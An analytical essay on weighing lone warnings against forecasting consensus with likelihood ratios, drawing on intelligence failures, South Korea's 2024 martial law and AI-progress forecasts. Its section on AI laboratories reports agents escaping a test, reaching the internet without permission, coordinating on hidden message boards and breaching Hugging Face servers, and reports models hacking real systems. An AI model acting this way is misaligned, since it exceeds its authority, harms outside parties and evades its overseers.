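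King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt were also still telling Washington on 31 July that Saddam's threats were only words. In ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016), an oral history, an American diplomat recalls that "all the Arabs were telling us this was a bluff". But he also says that Saddam had promised both Mubarak and the American ambassador, on the same day, not to use force while diplomacy continued. If the Arab leaders' confidence came from that promise, the officials were counting one source, Saddam himself, several times.

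Allen was not alone in warning of an invasion. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) compiled a day-by-day record of the crisis, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online. It includes a message of 19 July in which the DIA's Middle East officer told the agency's director that the Iraqi activity was "not a rehearsal". On 27 July the officer told Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq was going to invade. Yet the DIA officially assessed on 25 July that Iraq was unlikely to use military pressure, and on 27 July that the tension was subsiding.

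American intelligence also told the Bush administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade, according to a chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a US military archive. An analyst who heard both Allen and the DIA officer should not have multiplied their likelihood ratios, because both were judging the same troop movements.

The DIA's record is detailed enough to reconstruct how a forecast could have changed as the evidence came in. The table starts from a 5% chance of a full invasion after Saddam's speech. The ratios are guesses, and each allows for the evidence in the rows above it.

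| Date | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a full invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | More armoured units near the border, but no supply units with them | 2 | 10% |
| 25 July | Enough troops to occupy all of Kuwait in five days | 3 | 24% |
| 27 July | Supplies for the troops moving towards the border | 3 | 49% |
| 1 August | Artillery moving into position for an attack | 5 | 83% |

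The ratio for 25 July is only 3 because a convincing bluff also needs a large army. A forecast of 24% was reasonable that day, and not far from the 30% implied by Allen's memorandum. An analyst who still said 5% by 27 July was ignoring evidence.

Mitzel goes much further and argues that Saddam's speeches alone made the invasion a near certainty by 17 July. That is hard to accept because Saddam had been making threats for months, including one to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and most had come to nothing. Allen told Mitzel that the speeches weren't a defining part of his own analysis.

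Allen's earlier record would not have helped officials much in judging his 1990 warning. In October 1973 he was among the CIA analysts who assured President Nixon's government that Egypt and Syria were unlikely to attack Israel. NHPR's *The CIA And The Hazards Of Middle East Forecasting* (2013) reports that he helped write a bulletin saying Egypt's exercises did not look like preparations for an offensive. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal within hours. Allen later said that Israel's confident denials had greatly influenced the CIA's assessments, much as the Arab leaders' denials would influence officials in 1990.

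Penney's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes analysts who doubted that Egypt's president would start a war he knew he would lose. As in Cuba and Kuwait, the consensus was that a leader wouldn't do something so plainly against his interests. That argument is usually good, but it is weakest when the leader is already moving the equipment he would need.

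### South Korea, 2024

In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, an opposition lawmaker in South Korea, warned that President Yoon Suk Yeol was about to declare martial law. Yoon did so on the night of 3 December and sent troops to parliament. Less than three hours later, lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

Almost nobody expected South Korea's martial law declaration. Engel (2024), in *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, writes that most people took Kim's warning as "partisan banter", and "for good reason". South Korea had been a democracy since 1987, and power had passed peacefully between the main parties. Engel, who lives there, was shocked too.

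Kim's public evidence was thin. He pointed to Yoon's choice of an old schoolmate as defence minister and to the president's attacks on "anti-state forces". Presidents often appoint friends and denounce their opponents without declaring martial law. Others in Kim's party repeated the warning, but they had the same political reasons as he did to believe it and to say it.

An earlier alarm came in November 2016, when Choo Mi-ae, then the leader of the same party, said that President Park Geun-hye's government was preparing for martial law. Park never declared it, but Engel notes that a plan for it did exist in her final days in office, including a way to stop parliament from voting it down. Choo's warning counts as a false alarm if judged only by the outcome, although it may have been closer to the truth than most people thought.

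There had been no martial law for 37 years before Kim's warning, so the half-event rule used earlier for AI laboratories gives a rate of about 1.4% a year, or 0.5% over the four months that followed. Suppose the opposition would certainly give such a warning before a real declaration, and would also give one in a fifth of equally tense periods when nothing was coming. The warning is then five times as likely when a declaration is coming, which raises the forecast to about 2.5%. People who dismissed the warning entirely were wrong, but a forecast of 30% would have required much better evidence than Kim offered in public.

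Two days after the declaration, Kim said he was "100 percent certain" that Yoon would try again. Yoon made no second declaration. Parliament failed to impeach him on 7 December because too few members voted, but impeached him on 14 December with 204 of 300 votes, which suspended his powers. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

Pressure from parliament and the public may have stopped a second attempt. But a forecast of 100% doesn't allow for that possibility, and it gets the worst possible score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules when the event doesn't happen. Within a week, Kim had become famous for one correct warning and then raised a false alarm. Denrell and Fang's work on bold forecasters suggests that this is unsurprising.

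### Cases chosen by their outcome

These three warnings are famous because the events happened. If Khrushchev had sent only anti-aircraft missiles, few people would now remember McCone's honeymoon cables. Organisations remember their own forecasts selectively in the same way. The DIA now says on its website that it forecast an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait years in advance, based on a scenario it had circulated. But its record of the crisis also includes a November 1989 assessment that Iraq was unlikely to take military action against Kuwait.

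The best-known attempt to draw general lessons from such cases is *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat. They examine seven disasters that somebody had predicted, including the invasion of Kuwait, which Allen had warned about, Hurricane Katrina's flooding of New Orleans, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They call someone who is wrongly ignored a *Cassandra*, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

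Clarke and Eddy use these cases to draw up a checklist for recognising the next Cassandra. It covers the warning, the people who have to act on it, the person who gives it and the critics. Their typical Cassandra is a proven expert who relies on data, thinks independently and feels personally responsible for sounding the alarm. He or she may also be anxious or abrasive. Often nobody has experienced such a disaster before, so people find it hard to imagine.

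All seven past warnings came true, so they can't show how many people who gave false alarms share these features. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 lone warnings come true, and 90% of the people who gave those 50 are experts who rely on data.

| Share of false alarms that also come from such experts | Likelihood ratio | Chance that such an expert's warning comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 32% |

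A book about the 50 successes would read the same in both situations.

Clarke and Eddy also apply the checklist to seven warnings that were still unsettled in 2017. This is a fairer test because they had to choose the warnings before knowing the results. One warning was about a pandemic, which arrived within three years. But most of the others, such as those about asteroid impacts and nuclear winter, had no deadline, so it is hard to count them as false alarms no matter how long nothing happens.

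Allen's career is a reason to be careful with the personal items on the list. SourceWatch quotes a description of him as an "eccentric workaholic who often picked fights with superiors", which fits the type. But he had been wrong about war in 1973, and he made another grave mistake in February 1991, when he told Air Force planners that a shelter in Baghdad had become a command post and showed no sign of civilian use. American bombs killed more than 400 people there, mostly women and children.

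### Two alarms that came to nothing

In early 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests found a swine flu virus that had spread to more than 200 soldiers, and scientists thought it was related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter. He recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford agreed.

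The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine between October and December. The government then stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. There was roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

Most of the experts Sencer consulted supported him, so he was not a lone dissenter. But his warning would do well on Clarke and Eddy's checklist, because he was an expert with laboratory evidence of a danger that most people had never experienced. The warning was probably also reasonable. Influenza pandemics had begun in 1918, 1957 and 1968, or about one year in twenty. If evidence of a new virus spreading between people had a likelihood ratio of 5, the chance of a pandemic was about 21%. About four out of five such warnings would be false alarms even if everyone judged the evidence perfectly.

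The better criticism is that the forecast should have fallen over the summer. A virus capable of causing a pandemic would probably have caused outbreaks elsewhere by the end of the summer, and none appeared. Suppose there was only a 10% chance of such a quiet summer if a pandemic was coming. The forecast should then have dropped from 21% to less than 3% before the first vaccinations in October.

Iben Browning's 1990 earthquake forecast is closer to the running case. Browning, a climate consultant with a doctorate in biology, gave a 50% chance of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault in the central United States within about two days of 3 December, because he expected the pull of the sun and moon to be unusually strong. News reports said that he had predicted the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. A panel of earthquake scientists found no basis for the 1990 forecast and no evidence that he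 had named San Francisco in his earlier one. Schools in several states closed anyway, but no earthquake came.

The low starting probability alone should have kept most people calm. If the fault produces a major earthquake once in 500 years, the chance of one in any given five-day period is about 1 in 36,500. Browning's 50% forecast therefore implied a likelihood ratio of about 36,500. An analyst who trusted him enough to assign a ratio of 100 would still have put the chance at less than 0.3%.

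### What separates the warnings

The table compares the warnings. "Physical evidence" means something new that others could observe or measure, as opposed to an argument about someone's character or intentions.

| Warning | Expert in the subject? | New physical evidence? | Did the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCone, 1962 | Partly | Yes, anti-aircraft missiles | Yes |
| Allen, 1990 | Yes | Yes, troops and supplies | Yes |
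| Kim, August 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| Kim, December 2024 | No | Yes, the first declaration | No |
| Choo, 2016 | No | None made public | No |
| Sencer, 1976 | Yes | Yes, a new virus | No |
| Browning, 1990 | No | No | No |

Neither expertise nor physical evidence separates the true warnings from the false ones. Confidence doesn't either, since the most confident forecast was Kim's second one. Official disbelief is no more useful, because the authorities rejected both McCone's argument and Browning's but accepted Sencer's. A dissenter who says "they laughed at the last person who was right" therefore gives the analyst no evidence.

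Two questions look useful, although seven hand-picked cases can't prove it. The first is how often the same sign has appeared before with nothing following. Strong tides usually pass without a major earthquake, so they should get a likelihood ratio close to 1. Armies rarely bring up supplies and artillery for a bluff, so that sign should get a higher ratio. This question is about the evidence, so an analyst can ask it even when the dissenter has no track record.

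The other is whether new evidence keeps arriving after the warning. It did in Kuwait, where signs of an attack grew stronger each week, and in Cuba once reports from the ground began to mention large missiles. It didn't after the outbreak at Fort Dix. Kim's first warning is the exception, because the public saw little more to support it between August and December. A small group planning in secret may leave no evidence, so a lack of new evidence should reassure an analyst less about a coup than about an epidemic.

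In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, counting both successes and failures. The analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident. But these were an organisation's ordinary forecasts, so we can't infer from them how often a lone dissenter is right.

To find that out, someone would have to record lone warnings on the day people make them, each with a stated event and deadline, and wait for the deadlines to pass. If one in twenty comes true, it would take about 200 warnings to get ten that do. An analyst who records one a month will have 60 after five years, and perhaps three will have come true. Three is too few to test a checklist like Clarke and Eddy's, but the other 57 would be a record of false alarms that nobody selected with hindsight.

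## Warnings of sudden jumps in AI ability

Dated forecasts about AI are a fairer record than a handful of famous warnings, because hundreds of people have made them and organisers have scored them whether or not they came true. An analyst can use these records to check whether the consensus on AI tends to be wrong in one direction. If forecasters regularly underestimate progress, a consensus forecast of 5% for a sudden jump is too low, and the analyst should raise it before adjusting for any dissenter. In such a period, anyone who is always more bullish than the consensus will also look skilful, even without special knowledge.

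### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before the launch of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later occurred.

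| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence for trusting the experts about AI, because all four results came largely from the rapid improvement of language models and so were far from independent. If together they are worth no more than one typical result, the ratio is only about 2.8.

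Using a ratio of 65 instead of 2.8 can make only a small difference to a forecast. Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. An analyst who had trusted the two groups equally would now weight the experts' view at 74% with the lower ratio and 98% with the higher one. The weighted average of the two forecasts would then be 6.9% or 8.9%. Either figure still needs updating for four years of news.

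Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Some of the experts' apparent insight into AI may therefore be greater optimism about technology in general. An analyst who shifted every technology forecast toward faster progress because of the AI results would have made the hydrogen forecast worse.

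Equal accuracy is also weak evidence of who would notice a sudden jump. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The tournament doesn't help an analyst choose between people's views on catastrophe either, since the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

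### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The errors of 2022 might have been a one-off, since few people had used a chatbot then. A newer test is an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
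| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group showed no consistent bias on benchmarks. It was almost exactly right on two, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. Its large errors were on revenue, which it underestimated by nearly half, and public concern, which it overestimated threefold.

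The respondents were not typical, though, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who gave such early dates predicted benchmark results no more accurately than the others, and if anything slightly less so. So a dissenter's bold long-term forecast is a poor guide to how accurately they will predict the next year.

A more conventional group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, did worse. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI systems had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

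*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this and other forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, found by its AI. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

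Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 in the AI Digest survey, was also fairly accurate. In January 2026 she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks that year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If those figures were well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. In mid-August she judged on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that AI had probably done three of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad. It had also met one of the harder forecasts "in spirit", by proving results good enough for a top mathematics journal. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but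 her probabilities were still fairly accurate.

Progress on tests may also overstate progress at work. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of figure cover different work, so they don't contradict each other. But a forecaster who underestimated progress on benchmarks may have been right about progress on research tasks inside a company, or even overestimated it.

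Up to late 2026, forecasters outside the most bullish circles underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks and in mathematics, as well as its revenue. This record is a reason to raise consensus forecasts in those areas, but not forecasts of unemployment or public opinion.

### ARC-AGI-3 and what counts as a jump

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve all of its puzzle-like environments, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

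The rise from 1% to 70.3% is a jump in the ordinary sense, but it may not be a break from a trend. Todd admits he overlooked that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Going from 1% to 70.3% takes just over six doublings, or about one every 40 days. If the score doubled at a steady rate, it would have been about 8% after four months. A forecaster who then extended a straight line from 1% through 8% would have predicted 16% for November.

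Several of the large errors were of this kind. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey got Cybench wrong because they reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. A dissenter who warns of a "sudden jump" may only be extrapolating more carefully than everyone else. The analyst can check this without judging the dissenter by plotting the scores on a logarithmic scale and extending the line.

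Some sudden jumps in AI ability are real. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% within about a month of the test's release. Respondents' forecasts for the end of 2025 were typically about 30% too low if made before the announcement and about 10% too high if made afterwards. People who have just seen one jump may expect the next too soon.

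One benchmark on which scores rose quickly can't provide a base rate for jumps. Designers of new benchmarks often choose tasks that current models fail, so a score near zero at launch partly reflects that choice. To estimate how often scores rise this fast, the analyst would have to list every benchmark launched in the same period, including those on which models still do badly. AI Impacts' historical survey can't replace that list, because only two of its trends concerned AI.

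### One dissenter's whole record

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose account of the Good Judgment Project was mentioned earlier, is a good test case for how to judge a dissenter's record. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the future of AI. He made his best guess about 2022, assumed it was true, guessed what would follow in 2023, and so on. He warned readers that he fully expected "the actual world to diverge quickly" from the story.

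Five years later, he went through the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Forecast in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn it back within about a year | Largely correct |
| In 2024 the United States and China are fighting over chip exports | Correct, but American controls began in 2022 |
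| In 2024 new chip plants ease the shortage | Wrong: the plants were late and the shortage grew |
| In 2025 developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering | Correct |
| In 2025 AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts, which leads to useful agents | Diplomacy came in 2022, and agents came by another route |
| In 2026 AI assistants do serious work, with no visible effect on world economic growth | Correct |
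| By 2026 AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into ideological territories | Wrong |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. That praise is too generous, but his essay is still impressive. Its successes are mostly about what AI models would be able to do, while its clearest failures are about factories and politics. This is a reason to trust him more on a jump in AI ability than on a crisis in a government or company.

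Collier suggests that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo replies that chip plants were only one example. He also predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, but the real number was in the billions. One error about chip plants isn't enough to establish a general bias, but it is a good reason to look closely at any later forecast that depends on building things quickly.

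The analyst can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from the essay, because it contains almost no probabilities and each year's story depends on the one before. Only a rough comparison is possible. If someone with real insight into AI would produce an essay this accurate one time in five, and an enthusiast without it would do so by luck one time in fifty, the essay has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of insight. If only one in ten bold AI forecasters has such insight, the chance that Kokotajlo does is 53%. When Collier asked how much his record should move people towards his newer forecasts, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", which fits this calculation quite well.

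The newer forecasts began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. According to a later note, 2027 was the single year the authors thought most likely, and their median dates were somewhat later. The 2021 essay is a proper reason for trusting this warning because it came first.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put real progress at about 65% of its pace. At that rate, changes that the scenario fits into a year take about 18 months. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The overall figure rises to 75% if every prediction, rather than every category of prediction, gets equal weight.

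By August, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. These are large moves for eight months, but he published reasons for each, such as METR's newer measurements.

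In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Kokotajlo's forecasting model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the estimate is about right, Kokotajlo, one of the best-known dissenters on AI, underestimated progress in 2026 after overestimating it in 2025.

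### Bold forecasts that failed

An analyst who looks only at Kokotajlo will overrate AI dissenters as a group. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the loudest public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. The one success was gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The site marks these four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
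- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

All four men had excellent reasons to know about AI. Hinton helped to invent its methods, and the others run companies that build it.

For decades, enthusiasts expected too much of AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 another founder, Marvin Minsky, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. A forecaster who had shifted the consensus toward faster progress that year would have made it less accurate.

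Neither list can be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because one site picks predictions for being loud and the other collects only failed and still-open predictions. Grading can also be subjective. The Ledger counts Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judge a similar passage in *AI 2027*, about AIs in 2025 working more like employees, to be fairly accurate.

Many of the recent misses look more like errors of timing than false alarms. Todd finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months typically arrived in six to 18 months. If the wait is equally likely to be anything in that range, an event promised within six months has a 50% chance of happening within a year. The same promise gives almost no support to a forecast that the event will happen within six months.

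### Correcting the consensus first

Suppose the ten forecasters from the running case are asked whether any AI model will pass a certain difficult test within a year. Nine of them say 5%, and the dissenter's warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If we start from the 5% consensus without adjusting it, the warning raises the odds from 1/19 to 3/19, and the forecast becomes about 14%.

Before doing this, the analyst could look up similar AI questions to which the same group gave about 5%. Suppose there were 50 and the event happened in six, or 12%. (No published record supplies this figure.) If 5% had been the right forecast and the questions were independent, the chance of six or more events would be only about 4%. The analyst would therefore have some reason to think the group's forecasts are too low. Starting from 12%, the same warning would raise the forecast to 29%.

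Six events is a small sample, and AI results tend to surprise everyone at the same time. If one new model passed four of the six tests, the evidence is much weaker than it looks. The analyst might therefore add 50 imaginary questions to the 50 real ones and assume the event happened in 5% of the imaginary ones, which gives (6 + 2.5)/100, or 8.5%.

| Starting probability | After a warning with a ratio of 3 |
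|---|---|
| 5%, the consensus as stated | 14% |
| 8.5%, partly corrected | 22% |
| 12%, fully corrected | 29% |

Fully correcting the consensus raises the odds by a factor of 2.6, almost as much as the warning does, so checking the consensus is about as important as checking the dissenter's record.

The past questions must include the ones where nothing happened. We can't turn the tournament's 9.7% and 24.6% into a correction, because they are averages for four results that happened. We would need to know how often AI fell short on other questions that people had given 10%.

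The correction should also be based on the past forecasts of the group being corrected. The AI Digest's respondents predicted the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 almost exactly, while most of the expert panel expected a lower score than that even at the end of 2026. Raising both groups' forecasts by the same factor to correct the panel's would make the respondents' too high.

It also needs to be recent, because forecasters learn. Todd noticed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and found that his later forecasts were more accurate. The expert panel has also had a chance to adjust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, in which members forecast AGI again and revised their 2025 answers about AI's effect on society. If the nine have already raised their forecast to 5% because they were too cautious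 last year, a correction based on last year's errors would raise it a second time.

### When the dissenter says that everyone is too slow

Many AI dissenters argue that the consensus has been too slow for years and still is. That may be true, but an analyst who has already corrected the consensus for being too slow has taken that argument into account.

Suppose the dissenter has a record on 161 technology questions, each about an event to which the consensus gave about a 5% chance. Fifty of the events involved AI, and six of those happened. The other 111 involved other technologies, and one happened. The dissenter warned of all 50 AI events and none of the others. That means warning of 6 of the 7 events that happened, a hit rate of 86%, and 44 of the 154 that didn't, a false-alarm rate of 29%. The likelihood ratio is exactly 3.

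Events happened on 4.3% of the 161 questions, and a warning with a ratio of 3 raises that to 12%, which is just the rate for AI questions. The dissenter has added only the knowledge that AI moves faster than the consensus expects. An analyst who starts from a corrected 12% and multiplies the odds by 3 again gets 29% and counts the speed of AI twice. On AI questions alone, this dissenter always warns, so the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 12%.

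If the dissenter had been more selective, warning of five of the six AI events that happened and only 12 of the 44 that didn't, the ratio among AI questions alone would be about 3, and 29% of the warnings would be correct. The analyst should therefore work out the ratio from AI questions only, or ask the dissenter what is different about this test and this year. A model result that the nine haven't seen would be a new reason, but "people always underestimate AI" is not.

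Several dissenters can also base their warnings on the same new evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their November forecasts, in which they all expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who were reconsidering their dates after the same report, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An analyst who hears these warnings should count METR's estimate once, then ask whether anyone who repeats it has evidence of their own.

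## Warnings from inside AI laboratories

Current and recent employees of AI laboratories are the dissenters most likely to have private evidence. One of them may warn that the company is heading for an accident, a fight over who runs it, or a dangerous release. An analyst would normally test a private fact by telling it to the other nine forecasters and asking them to forecast again. That is harder here because the employee often can't share the fact and nobody outside the company can confirm it.

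### What employees can see

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity on the board, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. Many of the key events leading to the break-in took place between 7 and 13 July.

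An employee who knew what the team had seen in May could have warned of an accident about six weeks ahead, when outsiders had no comparable evidence. Access like this can raise the hit rate, but only for accidents with warning signs that the employee is in a position to see. Suppose signs appear inside the company before 80% of accidents, and a particular employee would see them in half of those cases. Even if that employee always speaks up, the hit rate is 40%. Someone in the sales department may know no more than the public, and a former employee's knowledge goes out of date as new models replace the ones they worked on.

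Outsiders can rarely check such a warning, even afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out May and June, when the early signs appeared. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI also said nothing for weeks about another incident, in which a model took over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board for agents. During those weeks, an analyst tracking the accuracy of warnings could have recorded a correct one as a false alarm.

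### Money, rivalry and worry

Employees usually hold shares in the company, so they can lose money if people believe their warnings. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and said in its exit documents that it might cancel their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, refused to sign although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI has since dropped the condition. Someone who accepts such a loss to remain free to criticise the company is probably sincere rather than seeking attention, but may still worry too easily.

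Safety jobs attract people who were already worried, so a safety researcher's warning may partly reflect what they believed before they joined. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes technology companies hiring idealistic workers and asking them to build safeguards. Suppose a safety researcher put the chance of an accident within a year at 20% when they joined, and now puts it at 30%. Dividing the new odds by the old gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, which would raise an analyst's forecast from 2% to 3.4%.

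Leaving a laboratory removes some incentives and adds others. Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI on preparing for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 to work with fewer constraints. As Fortune (2024) reported, he wrote that urgent warnings are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". That suspicion has some basis, because a company can gain if people think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. But a former employee who starts a nonprofit needs donors, one with a book needs readers, and one who joins a rival gains when the old employer looks reckless.

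Rivals' statements about each other need the same caution. After OpenAI announced a pause in training in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that may require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had a commercial reason to make that argument whether or not it was true. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it had admitted that its own models had hacked real systems during testing. The admission is better evidence than the argument, because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from it.

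### Silence bought by contract

When one employee warns and nine colleagues who could see the same evidence don't, the nine may disagree, or they may have signed agreements not to speak. Suppose each of the ten, if free to speak, would warn before 40% of accidents and in 5% of periods without one. The starting probability of an accident is 2%.

| Why the nine are silent | Likelihood ratio of the warning and the silence together | Forecast |
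|---|---|---|
| All ten are free to speak, and the nine disagree | 0.13 | 0.3% |
| Contracts and money deter three-quarters of would-be warnings from all ten | 3.5 | 6.6% |
| Contracts forbid the nine to warn at all | 8 | 14% |

In the middle row, the deterrent cuts each person's hit rate to 10% and false-alarm rate to 1.25%. A single warning still has a likelihood ratio of 8, but each silence is now much weaker evidence against the event. The 0.3% is too low for real colleagues, who talk to one another and so don't judge independently, but the order of the three rows would stay the same.

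The deterrent may suppress false warnings more than true ones. If people risk their shares only when they are very sure, the deterrent might halve the hit rate to 20% but cut the false-alarm rate to 1%. A lone warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 and raise the forecast to 29%.

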